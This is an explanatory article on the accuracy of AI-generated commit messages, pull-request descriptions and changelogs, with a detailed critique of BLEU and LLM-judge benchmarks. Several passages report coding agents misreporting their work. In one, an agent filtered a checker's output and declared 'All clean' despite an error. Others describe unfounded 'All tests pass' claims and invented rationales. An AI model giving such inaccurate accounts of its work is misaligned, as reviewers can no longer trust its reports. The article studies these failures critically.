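# How accurate are AI-generated commit messages, pull-request descriptions and changelogs?

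## What are these descriptions, and what makes one accurate?

When someone changes a software project's code, the project's records usually include a short text about the change, so that other people can learn what happened without reading the code. These texts are mainly commit messages, pull-request descriptions and changelogs, together called "change descriptions" here. Developers used to write most of them. Language models now write many, as do coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little or no step-by-step direction. An accurate change description contains nothing untrue or unfounded about the change, its purpose or the work behind it, and leaves out no significant part of the change.

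### The texts and their readers

Programmers keep a project's files, including its code, in a folder called a repository, and a version-control system such as Git stores past versions. A diff compares two versions of their text line by line, marking removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. To save a change, a programmer makes a commit and attaches a commit message. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines a commit message in its glossary as a short text that "communicates the change the commit is introducing".

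On most shared projects, people work on a branch, a parallel version of the project, instead of changing the main version directly. They then open a pull request (PR), a proposal to bring the branch's commits into the main version. A title and a description introduce the proposal. Another developer, the reviewer, reads them along with the diff, may comment or ask for changes, and approves or rejects the proposal. The change enters the main version only when it is merged, so the reviewer reads the description while the change can still be stopped. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 34% of PRs had no description. An automated description may therefore be added where there would otherwise be none, rather than replace one that a person wrote carefully.

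Commit messages remain in use longer. Google's guide for its engineers, *Writing good CL descriptions* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's unit of change), says that hundreds of people may read a description over the years. Some will be searching for a change they half remember. Others will be investigating a bug. GitHub's "blame" view shows who last modified each line and when, so they can trace a suspicious line to the commit that changed it. By then the author may have forgotten the reason for the change or left the project. According to the guide, a description should explain both what changed and why, because source code may show what a program does without showing why it exists.

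Changelogs serve people further from the code, including users who will never open a diff. Keep a Changelog, a widely adopted convention whose second major version came out in June 2026, defines a changelog as a curated list of the notable changes in each version of a project. Release notes draw on the same material to announce a single version. People read either one when they upgrade and want to know what will break. According to the convention, an incomplete changelog can mislead as much as having none, because readers assume it is complete.

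### One change, four faulty descriptions

Picture an online shop whose program asks another computer for a customer's orders. Such requests sometimes fail, so the program needs a limit on how long it waits (a timeout) and a rule about asking again (a retry). Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* counts both among the essential tools for systems that have to live with failures. Someone now submits this diff:

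```diff
- REQUEST_TIMEOUT = 30
+ REQUEST_TIMEOUT = 60

  def fetch_orders():
-     try:
-         return send_request("/orders", timeout=REQUEST_TIMEOUT)
-     except Timeout:
-         return send_request("/orders", timeout=REQUEST_TIMEOUT)
+     return send_request("/orders", timeout=REQUEST_TIMEOUT)
```

Before the change, the program sent a request, waited up to 30 seconds for an answer, and if none came, tried once more with the same limit. Now it sends one request and waits up to 60 seconds. The longest possible wait is still a minute, but the program no longer makes a second attempt, which could have succeeded if the first request was lost.

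"Raise the order-request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and remove the retry" would be an accurate commit message. The four below are not. (Tests, in the second and fourth, are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should.)

| Description | Error | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Raise the order-request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds." | Omission: the deleted retry is missing | The diff |
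| "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds, remove the retry and add tests for slow responses." | False claim: the diff adds no tests | The diff |
| "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds and remove the retry to help mobile users." | Unsupported reason: nothing available to the writer establishes this purpose | The project's history, or the author |
| "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds and remove the retry. All tests pass." | False work report: nobody ran the tests | A log of the work |

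### What it takes to catch each one

The false claim is the easiest to expose, because a reader can look through the diff for new tests and find none. The reader needs the whole, current diff. A PR can hold several commits, and the tests might be in another of them. Code also often changes during review, which is why Google's guide recommends rereading the description before submitting. If a reviewer had the retry restored, an unedited "remove the retry" would become false.

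Comparing a description with the diff also reveals omissions, but someone has to judge which ones matter, because every description leaves something out. Leaving out the retry matters because, although everything in the shortened message is true, a colleague who remembers that the program asks twice would wrongly conclude that customers may now wait two minutes. Which omissions matter also depends on the reader. A reviewer needs to know about the retry in any case, but a changelog for the shop's customers could reasonably omit it if they would never notice the difference.

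Omissions can also hide malicious changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, describe a 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript library. A malicious commit made the library depend on a new package containing a backdoor built to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. According to their account, the commit message described a routine update. The added dependency was visible in the diff.

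Zhang and colleagues use the term message-code inconsistency for a message that does not accurately reflect its diff because it omits, exaggerates or misrepresents changes. To test whether models can spot these mismatches, they had language models corrupt good commit messages in seven ways. Four insert a wrong function name, file name, component or type of operation. The other three add a feature that the diff lacks, drop a significant part of the change, or alter the stated purpose. No category covers untrue statements about testing, which would be very hard to identify from the message and diff alone.

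A change's purpose is harder to check this way. Nothing in the timeout diff mentions phones, but the change may still have been made for mobile users. The project's issue list, where people report problems and request improvements, might contain a complaint from someone on a slow mobile connection. That complaint would support the stated reason, provided the writer had access to it. If no such record exists, only the person who wanted the change can confirm the reason.

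In *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models*, Lopes, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a real diff that replaced a call to `deactivate()` with a call to `close()`, and asked for a commit message with a justification. ChatGPT answered that `deactivate()` was no longer the correct method in the current version of Android, although the diff did not mention Android. The researchers found that Android's developers had indeed deprecated the method (marked it as one to stop using), but in July 2012, and the commit was from March 2010. In the original message, the developer attributed the change to an old copy-and-paste bug. Someone with only the diff, or even with the diff and today's Android documentation, would have had no reason to reject ChatGPT's version.

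"All tests pass" is a different sort of statement, because it concerns what somebody did rather than what the code contains. The timeout diff is identical whether its author ran every test or none. Running the tests later can show that the code works, but not that anyone had checked before the description was posted. Verifying the statement requires a record of the commands and their results. Many projects have part of this record because they set up status checks, which automatically build and test each commit and display the outcome on the PR. These checks cover only the tests that the project has configured them to run.

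*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with the records of their sessions. One case shows that a log needs to include the output that would confirm or contradict a report. An agent ran a code checker but filtered its output, keeping a line that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent then reported "All clean." That line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later run found a formatting error. Even session records cannot always settle whether a claim was accurate. Of 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time.

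### From templates to agents

Programs that write change descriptions are older than language models, and they differ most usefully in what they have to go on.

Early tools worked by rules. *ChangeScribe*, by Linares-Vásquez, Cortés-Coy and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name from the mid-2010s that compares two versions of a Java program, identifies which classes, methods and statements differ, and fills in sentence templates. For one commit to the search engine Apache Solr, the developers had written "SOLR-2592: realtime-get support". ChangeScribe's message began "This is a state update modifier commit" and then listed changes such as the removal of an unused function. The tool's makers considered this message more descriptive. It was more detailed, but the tool had no link to the issue tracker, so it could not look up what SOLR-2592 referred to.

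A template tool is unlikely to make up a detail about mobile users, since it has no template for them. It can still leave things out, and ChangeScribe did so partly by design. Some developers found long messages superfluous, so the tool let them set an impact threshold and gave details only for classes whose changes affected enough of the rest of the commit.

Retrieval tools search an archive for the most similar earlier change and reuse its message, as *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. One of them treats each diff as a bag of words and measures the overlap. The output of such a tool is always a message that somebody wrote about a different change. Lopes and colleagues note that it tends to be inaccurate when the archive holds nothing similar.

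Neural models learned from the same kind of archive but generated new sentences. Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, treated the diff as a foreign language and the commit message as its translation. Their model estimates p(y|x), the probability of a message y given a diff x, and is trained to make the messages people wrote as probable as possible. They started from about two million commits in 1,000 popular Java projects and kept only messages built around a verb and its object, such as "adds support for 9 inch tablet screen size".

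The model accepted at most 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks) of diff, so a diff twice as long as the timeout change would be too long. The researchers also removed issue numbers, because so many unique identifiers enlarged the vocabulary, but this removed the references to discussions where the reasons for a change are often found. They said the model could reproduce patterns from past commits, and did not claim that it could offer new insights about new types of change. Since its messages tended to be either very good or very bad, they added a filter that prints a warning in place of any message predicted to be poor.

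General language models such as ChatGPT removed the need to train on commits. Lopes and colleagues pasted each diff into a new chat, so the model had only the diff and what it had learned from training on a vast amount of text and code. The Android explanation presumably came from that training. These models explain changes fluently, whether or not anything in the project supports the explanation.

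Many everyday tools still work from the diff. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, its AI assistant, Copilot writes PR summaries from a prompt that contains the diffs of the changed files. It leaves out files with more than 400 added and deleted lines, so it omits heavily rewritten files by design. The summary doesn't update when the code changes later; someone has to request a new one. Other tools fetch more context. OMG, a research system covered in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), looks up related issue reports and PR titles and passes them to GPT-4 with the code. Such material could confirm or refute the claim about mobile users.

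Coding agents, unlike the older tools, describe work they have done themselves. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the resources available to its agent: the task prompt, the repository, by default the project's issues and past PRs, and a temporary computer on which it can run tests. The agent also writes the commit messages. If an agent deleted the retry, its prompt may include the instruction to do so, and its session may include the results of any tests it ran. Like the older tools, it can't see a reason that nobody wrote down in the prompt or the project.

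An agent sees more than the diff, so there is more it can misreport. A tool that receives only a diff has no basis for writing "All tests pass", and a reader who knows how the tool works can discount the sentence. The same sentence is believable from an agent, which could have run the tests, so a reader has to check the session log. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit by its cloud agent has carried a permanent link to the full session record since March 2026. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that anyone with access to the repository can see these cloud sessions by default. Sessions that run on a developer's machine stay private unless the developer shares them, so a reviewer may receive the agent's description without the record needed to check it.

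## Why do benchmark scores say so little about accuracy?

Researchers compare commit-message generators by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of past commits with a method for scoring the results. The usual method compares each generated message with a reference message, the one the original developer wrote. This comparison leaves out the diff, so an accurate message can score lower than a false one that shares more of the developer's words. Some newer studies use a language model as the grader instead. The model can read the diff, but researchers often instruct it to judge something broader than accuracy.

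### How BLEU scores a message

Most of this research has used BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences in a generated text also appear in the reference text.

Take a simpler version of the online shop's commit, one that raises the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and leaves the retry alone. Suppose the developer wrote "increase request timeout to 60 seconds" and a tool produces "decrease request timeout to 60 seconds". Five of the tool's six words match. The six words form five pairs of neighbours, and only "decrease request" is missing from the reference, so four pairs out of five match. So do three of the four triples and two of the three quadruples. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root:

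(5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) = (1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76

A brevity penalty then lowers the score of short messages, which could otherwise score well with a few safe words. If the generated message has c words and the reference has r, BLEU leaves the score unchanged when c is greater than r and multiplies it by e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Here both have six words, so the factor is 1 and the score stays at 0.76. Every word and phrase in the message "increase request timeout to 60" appears in the reference, but the penalty would reduce its score from 1 to 0.82. Leaving out "seconds" therefore lowers the score by 0.18, compared with 0.24 for reversing the meaning of the change.

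Suppose another tool writes "wait up to one minute for a reply". This is true, but it shares only the word "to" with the reference. No pair of words matches, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Some versions of BLEU avoid this by smoothing, for instance by adding one to both the matches and the total for pairs, triples and quadruples. That raises the true message's score to 0.14 and the false one's to 0.80.

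| Message | True? | Words | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | BLEU | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "decrease request timeout to 60 seconds" | No | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| "wait up to one minute for a reply" | Yes | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 | 0.14 |

Two other common scores, ROUGE-L and METEOR, work similarly, and neither takes the diff into account. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word, so it penalizes paraphrases less.

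### The same messages, ranked differently

Research papers usually multiply BLEU by 100 and report a single score, but that score depends on which version of BLEU they use. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, found three versions in use. B-Moses has no smoothing. B-Norm smooths as above and ignores capitalization. B-CC smooths in another way and treats "Fix" and "fix" as different words. When the reference was "Fix merge conflicts" and a model wrote "fix merge conflicts", B-Moses gave 0, B-Norm gave 100 and B-CC gave 25.

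Switching versions could also change which model scored highest. On one dataset, the neural model CoDiSum beat NNGen, the retrieval tool that treats each diff as a bag of words, by 15.45 to 9.07 under B-Norm, but NNGen won by 3.04 to 1.74 under B-Moses.

To choose between the versions, Tao and colleagues had three experienced programmers rate 100 generated messages from 0 to 4, all of them messages on which the versions disagreed strongly. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the programmers' ratings and each version's scores, where 1 means both rank the messages in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.62 for B-Norm, 0.54 for B-CC and 0.20 for B-Moses.

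However, the programmers rated how similar in meaning each message was to its reference, so a message that repeated a developer's mistake would have received the top rating. The 0.62 is evidence that B-Norm detects similarity fairly well, but it is little evidence of accuracy. *Brevity is the Soul of Wit* (2025) justifies its use of B-Norm by citing a finding that it aligns best with human judgment of commit message quality, but the raters in the 2021 study judged only similarity in meaning to the reference.

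Even the result about likeness is uncertain. Dey, Vinayakarao and colleagues (2022) reused the same 100 ratings in *Evaluating Commit Message Generation: To BLEU Or Not To BLEU?* They obtained 0.71 for unsmoothed BLEU, compared with the earlier team's 0.20 for B-Moses, and concluded that smoothing reduces agreement with people. METEOR did better, at 0.75, and their modified version of it, Log-MNEXT, reached 0.83. Details of the calculation presumably matter a great deal, since the same ratings gave such different results. In any case, Log-MNEXT's advantage is in recognizing similar texts.

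### Poor references and leaky tests

Resemblance to the reference would be more useful if the references were good. *CommitBench* (Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo, 2024) gives an example where the reference was "modify the testcase". The diff changed a call from one that marks a buffer position to one that resets it. One version of a model wrote "Correctly reset the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec", which describes the change. Another version, trained on different data, wrote "modify the codec". The second message is nearly useless, but it scores higher because two of its three words match the reference.

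In the dataset that Jiang and colleagues built for their translation model, about 16% of the reference messages were trivial or written by bots, and these are easy to reproduce. When Tao and colleagues tested the model, it scored 94 under B-Norm on these messages and 19 on the rest.

Duplicate messages can raise scores too. In the same dataset, 29% of the messages in the test set also appeared in the training set, the part a model learns from. This helps NNGen, which reuses old messages. It scored 34.74 on this dataset and 9.07 on one without duplicates, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

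Scores also depend on how researchers divide commits between training and testing. Tao and colleagues built a larger dataset, MCMD, with 450,000 commits in each of five programming languages, drawn from 500 popular projects. With a random split, a model may train on a project's later commits and be tested on earlier ones. NNGen had the best average score on this split, 17.82. Its average fell to 9.86 when the researchers trained on older commits and tested on newer ones, and to 5.97 when no project appeared in both sets. PtrGNCMsg, a neural model that can copy words from the diff, had the best average in both of these harder tests, so the random split would have misled someone choosing a tool for a new project.

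Schall and colleagues tried to fix many of these faults. They started with 23.3 million commits and kept 1.66 million, about 7%. Their main filters overlap, so one commit can count in several rows:

| Reason for removal | Commits affected |
|---|---|
| Diff longer than 512 tokens | 13,296,820 |
| Mostly files outside six chosen programming languages | 11,252,158 |
| Message shorter than 8 tokens | 8,070,122 |
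| Changes to binary files, such as images | 4,026,669 |
| Bot as author | 807,335 |
| Trivial message, such as a version bump | 270,330 |
| Message not in English | 193,695 |
| Automatic message for undoing a commit | 65,868 |

They also removed commits with identical diffs and replaced issue numbers and web addresses with placeholders. The resulting dataset is cleaner, but it consists of small changes. The median diff before filtering had 662 tokens, so the length limit excludes more than half of all commits. A second version of the dataset allows 2,048 tokens. None of the filters checks whether a message is true of its diff, so a developer's false message of reasonable length would stay in as a reference answer.

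The CommitBench experiments included one score that needs no reference message, C-GOOD. It comes from a small model trained to recognize messages that state both what changed and why. Schall and colleagues point out that C-GOOD uses only the message, not the code. A well-formed message attached to the wrong commit could therefore score well.

### High scores without reading the code

The models in these early tests are now outdated, but they show how far a score can rise without any understanding of the change. *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (Dong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) examined the messages five of them wrote for Java commits. Between 86% and 90% of the generated messages fitted one of four stock patterns ("Add …", "Remove unused …" or "Remove unnecessary …", "Fix …" and "Don't …"), compared with 47% of the developers' own messages. "Fix" alone accounted for about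 half of the generated messages and a quarter of the human ones. For one commit, in which developers had trimmed a script before compiling it, all five models produced a vague "Fix" message.

The researchers then replaced every token in a diff with the mark at the start of its line, so that the input showed only which parts were added, removed or unchanged. In this form, a diff that raises a timeout from 30 to 60 is identical to one that lowers it from 60 to 30. The best model, FIRA, still scored 15.42 on BLEU, compared with 17.48 on the original diffs. Two of the other models scored less than 15.42 on the original diffs.

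This is partly because the marks in a diff carry some information. When a diff has only added lines, a message that begins with "Add" is often right. Models that learn this do well on commits whose human-written messages fit a pattern, where BLEU was about twice as high as on the others. Dong and colleagues found that many of the remaining stock messages were wrong, which the average score had hidden.

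### Do LLM judges check the facts?

An LLM judge, a language model asked to grade a text, needs no reference message. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* tested four models as judges. The researchers took 400 commits from CommitBench, half in Python and half in Java, each with its developer's message and a generated one. Six volunteers, all with more than five years of software development experience, scored every message from 0 to 4 on "What" (how accurately it captures the changes) and "Why" (how well it explains the reason for them). The volunteers could consult the project's repository and didn't know which messages a model had written.

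The judges received the diff, the message and the scoring criteria. The researchers chose GPT-4 with sample gradings and an instruction to reason step by step as the best configuration. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the volunteers' average for What and 0.78 for Why. On the generated messages, BLEU's correlations were 0.08 and 0.10. METEOR was the best of the older scores, at 0.42 and 0.20.

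The researchers looked at 101 messages that METEOR ranked in the bottom 30% but people ranked in the top 30% for What. In 45 cases, the message and the reference described the change from different but valid angles. In 32, the reference was vague or incomplete. Keeping only commits with good references raised METEOR's correlation for What to 0.53, but BLEU's only to 0.09.

GPT-4 is clearly a better grader than a count of matching words, but it is less clear whether it tests for truth. The What score covers both accuracy and completeness, so a middling mark might go to a message that is true but thin, or to a detailed one that contains a false claim. The Why score is even further from a factual check, because a judge with only the diff could reward the Android explanation that ChatGPT made up for a commit from 2010.

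The test may also have been easier than everyday use. Early ratings showed that most generated messages scored 3 or 4 on What, so the researchers told the models to write poor messages for a randomly chosen 20% of commits. This gave the scores a useful spread, but a judge can gain a lot of agreement by spotting the deliberately bad messages, which is easier than noticing one wrong word in a good message. The researchers advise against reading much into small differences, such as that between two models' scores of 3.78 and 3.71, because GPT-4 gave the same message a different What score about a quarter of the time.

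They described GPT-4's performance as human-level because its correlations with the volunteers' average were close to those between pairs of volunteers. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, object that the comparison favours GPT-4. An average of six people's ratings is less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. For a fairer comparison, they measured each volunteer's agreement with the median of the other five on the 400 developer-written messages. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

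| Rater | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, against the other five | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 nearly matches a person on Why but falls well short on What, the criterion closer to accuracy. The three newer models do somewhat better than GPT-4 on What and worse on Why. Human ratings are themselves an imprecise standard. All six volunteers gave the same What score to only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores were at least two points apart on 45%. Narrower questions may work better than a five-point scale that leaves experienced developers this divided.

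### Asking about truth directly

*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the scale with five yes-or-no criteria. A message fails the "authenticity" criterion if it mentions modifications that are absent from the change. Another criterion requires the message to account for all affected files. The criterion for reasons is weaker, because a message passes if it gives any reason, even an incorrect one.

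The new criteria reverse the old ranking. FIRA, the model that did so well without seeing any code, scored 5.4 on BLEU, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4.1. But FIRA passed on authenticity 69% of the time, while GPT-4.1 almost always passed.

The judge here was another language model, DeepSeek-V3. On 300 messages, its verdicts agreed with those of three developers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.849, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The developers agreed with one another at 0.817, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the judge is slightly more reliable than humans. But the comparison has the same weakness He and colleagues found in the earlier study. The judge was compared with a single set of answers that the developers had settled on after discussing their disagreements, which is less noisy than their individual answers.

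On authenticity alone, the judge was right about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate FIRA from GPT-4.1, but not to rank the study's six language models, whose pass rates were all between 98.5% and 100%, or to establish that they almost never make false claims. The sample of 300 also included output from weak older tools, whose errors are often easy to see.

The judge sometimes seems to have measured something other than authenticity. Messages by human developers passed the authenticity test only 49.6% of the time, less often than FIRA's, and it's hard to believe that half of them described changes that never happened. Their pass rates on three other criteria were almost the same, between 48% and 50%, so the judge may have been failing vague messages on all four criteria.

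The old scores remain in use. *CoRaCMG* (2025) reports BLEU and three similar scores while acknowledging that they capture meaning poorly and depend on the quality of developers' messages. *CAMGen* (2026) adds human ratings of content, reasons, impact and language for 50 commits. Of these recent studies, *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) comes closest to testing accuracy with people. Two raters, who could see the diff and the related issue, scored 16 generated messages for each of 50 commits on correctness, clarity and completeness. A sample of this size can show that a tool is often wrong, but detecting rare errors requires a larger one. A tool that made no mistakes in 50 messages could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

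## How often are generated commit messages wrong, and are they better than human ones?

In the most detailed count so far, small language models got between one in seven and one in five commit messages wrong. For *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had three models describe the same 268 diffs and checked all 804 messages by hand. Larger models probably do better, but there is less evidence on them. People who compare generated messages with developers' own usually prefer the generated ones, but developers often write very little, and few of these comparisons asked anyone to look for false claims.

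### A count by hand

Liu and colleagues drew their diffs at random from the test set of CommitBench, the filtered collection of mostly small changes. They fine-tuned (further trained) three models on CommitBench's own pairs of diffs and messages. CCT5 specializes in code changes and has 220 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are general models with roughly 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

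The researchers also tried versions of Llama and Qwen with 70 and 72 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. These scored below 10 on BLEU, compared with 15 to 17 for the fine-tuned models, so the researchers left them out. BLEU measures similarity to developers' wording rather than accuracy, so the larger models may well have been more accurate.

Two of the researchers labelled the messages by working through a decision tree:

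1. Does the message mean the same as the one the developer wrote? If so, it counts as correct.
2. If not, does it obviously deviate from the diff, the task or its own logic? If so, it is a hallucination. If the annotators can't tell without checking facts elsewhere, the label is "unsure".
3. If it doesn't deviate, does it specify what changed? "Minor refactoring in VRaptor" does not, so it is uninformative.

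| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the developer's message | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Different but informative | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Uninformative | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Unsure | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Hallucination | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |

Most of the hallucinations were incorrect descriptions of the diff or mentions of something absent from it. In a few cases, the message contradicted itself, copied the input or did not describe a change.

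With a sample of 268 diffs, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of four to five percentage points, so Qwen's lead over CCT5 could be due to chance. The messages rated unsure could change the results more. If all of them were false, the rates would rise to 25.1% for CCT5, 38.0% for Llama and 29.5% for Qwen, and CCT5 would have the lowest rate of the three.

### Disagreement over what counts as an error

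The annotators found the labels hard to apply. Their agreement on commit messages was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa in a pilot round, and 0.38 in a second round after they revised their guidelines. It rose to 0.96 only after they discussed their differences. They then split the remaining messages between them and checked each other's work. Another pair of annotators might have found noticeably different rates.

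One of the published examples looks like a labelling mistake. Nomad, a program that distributes work across a group of servers, can recover its configuration from a file called peers.json. The old code always read this file the same way. The new code uses that method for protocol versions below 3 and a different one for version 3 and above. CCT5 generated the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3".

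Liu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because they read the change as adding support for versions below 3. But those versions keep the old method, and version 3 gets a new one. The developer also described the change as adding support for version 3. CCT5's message seems about right, though one could quibble over "fix".

In another example, a diff replaced the variable `$testCase` with `$testCaseClass`. The annotators counted Llama's message about fixing a typo as a hallucination, but many developers would probably call the change a typo fix.

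A message that repeats a developer's false claim can also be wrongly counted as correct, because this happens at the first step, before anyone compares the message with the diff.

### Errors outside the count

The hallucination rates do not include omissions. Under the guidelines, a message can count as informative if it captures some aspects of a change and overlooks others. "Raise the order-request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" would therefore pass for the online shop's diff, even though that diff also deletes the retry.

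*CAMGen* gives a real example of this. A commit to Apache Hudi, a data-storage project, added support for a new way of organizing stored files. A language model given the diff and information about related code wrote "Refactor partition config options and fix instant write logic". The diff did change the options and the write logic, but the message didn't mention the new feature.

Unsupported reasons don't have a clear label in the scheme either. Under the guidelines, a reason that needs fact-checking is "unsure", but information absent from the diff is also a hallucination. The claim that a longer timeout helps mobile users could get either label. This overlap may have caused some of the annotators' disagreements.

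### Larger models, and a gap in 2026

Lopes and colleagues had earlier checked 108 messages from an early version of ChatGPT against their diffs. They judged 83% correct, compared with 13% of 100 messages from four older tools.

ChatGPT's 17% error rate is no lower than that of the small fine-tuned models, but its messages made many more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The researchers had asked for a justification each time, and the median message had 381 characters, not counting spaces, compared with 19 for the older tools. If each statement had an independent 3% chance of being false, a message with one statement would be wrong 3% of the time, and one with six would be wrong 1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17% of the time.

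The most common problem, found in 38 messages, was that ChatGPT missed the point because it knew too little about the project. Only about 18 messages failed the correctness check, so at least 20 of those 38 must have been correct despite missing the point. Ten messages misread the diff, sometimes because it was long and the model seemed to have used only part of it. Six made too many unsubstantiated statements, and three confused text in a document with changes to code.

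Errors also depended on how the diff was formatted. For 42 other diffs, Lopes and colleagues left out the line-number markers, as one of the older tools does, and only 45% of the resulting messages were correct. The two sets of diffs came from different sources, so the missing markers may not explain the whole drop, but a tool that trims its input to save space could be adding errors.

*An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* offers some evidence that stronger models make fewer mistakes. The researchers collected 200 messages by GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2 that had scored zero on BLEU and three similar measures. On reading them with their diffs, they judged 117 to be correct after all. The other 83 failed to reflect the purpose of the change:

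| Cause | Messages | Result of the attempted remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unsuitable examples in the prompt | 33 | Removing the examples fixed all 33 |
| Limits of the model | 29 | GPT-4 fixed 23 |
| Missing information about the project | 21 | None tried |

These messages had the worst possible scores, so 83 in 200 is not an error rate for ordinary use. A better model and a better prompt resolved most of the failures, but neither can supply information the model never received.

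All of these models are now old. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a hand count of errors in commit messages written by 2026 models. *CAMGen*, from October, reports similarity scores and ratings, and much of the year's research on coding agents has been about pull requests instead. Current models probably have a lower error rate than the early ChatGPT, but how much lower is unknown.

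### What developers write

Developers' own commit messages are often poor, so generated ones can match them without being very good. Lopes and colleagues cite a study of more than 23,000 Java projects in which 14% of commit messages were empty. Tian and colleagues found quality problems in 44% of the messages from five open-source projects. When Lopes and colleagues checked ChatGPT's messages, they also found many human-written ones that were incomplete, imprecise or wrong, and they considered 42% of ChatGPT's messages better than the originals.

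*Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's messages with developers' and found that the developers' more often failed to state what had changed or why. The sample somewhat favored GPT-3.5, because it included only commits on which GPT-3.5's BLEU score was less than half that of an older tool, RACE, and a vague human message can cause such a gap. The researchers also checked only whether a message gave a reason, not whether the reason was true.

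In one commit from the in-context learning study, a developer changed a web address in the Czech version of a program to that of a Czech page. The developer's message was "Update urls.js". DeepSeek-V2 wrote "Update Czech third-party URL", which is more useful. GPT-3.5 wrote "Fix wrong URL for Adobe third party in Czech version", which is even more specific, but the diff doesn't show that the old address was wrong.

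The developer's message contains nothing false but leaves out nearly everything. GPT-3.5's message describes the change better, though it makes one small claim that may be unfounded. A rater who prefers GPT-3.5's message is probably right, but is mainly judging that it leaves out less.

### Which messages people prefer

In *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers chose the best of eight commit messages for each of 366 diffs from popular Java projects. The messages were shuffled, and the researchers didn't know the source of each. One message came from the developer, three from language models (ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2) and four from older tools.

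A language model's message was chosen as the best 78% of the time and the developer's 13.1%. This exaggerates the difference a little, because there were three messages from language models and only one from the developer. Llama 2 70B's message was chosen 32.8% of the time and ChatGPT's 31.8%, which leaves about 13% for the smaller Llama, roughly the same as for the developers. Random choices would have given each message 12.5%.

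Sometimes the preferred message was clearly the more accurate one. In one diff, a developer gave a storage component's name the default value "default" and wrote the commit message "Fixing mongo storage provider name." Both raters chose ChatGPT's "Set default value for name in MongoDBStorageProvider." The smaller Llama's message, which neither rater chose, wrongly described the change as a fix to a naming convention.

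The in-context learning study used ratings instead of a single choice. Three volunteers, including computer science postgraduates and people from industry, scored messages for 100 commits from 1 to 5. They saw the diff, and the researchers shuffled the messages to hide their origins. One of the competitors was COME, a specialist tool that chooses between a message it generates and one it retrieves from a similar past change. COME had the best score on BLEU and the three other automatic measures on the older of the study's two main datasets, MCMD. The volunteers' average ratings for 50 commits from that dataset were very different:

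| Author of the message | BLEU on the full test set | Informativeness | Conciseness | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | (reference) | 3.55 | 3.98 | 4.31 |
| COME | 25.07 | 3.15 | 4.37 | 4.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.04 | 4.08 | 4.59 | 4.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 18.05 | 4.05 | 4.44 | 4.69 |

The researchers attribute this to COME having learned from the dataset's poor messages to write similar ones, which raises its BLEU score. The two language models also beat the developers on all three criteria. They did so again on 50 newer commits, where the developers scored 3.65 for informativeness, compared with 3.99 for GPT-3.5 and 4.13 for DeepSeek-V2.

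The study reports that GPT-3.5 scored 42.1% higher than COME for informativeness. That figure averages the ratings of the volunteers and GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge. In the volunteers' ratings alone, the advantage was about 30%.

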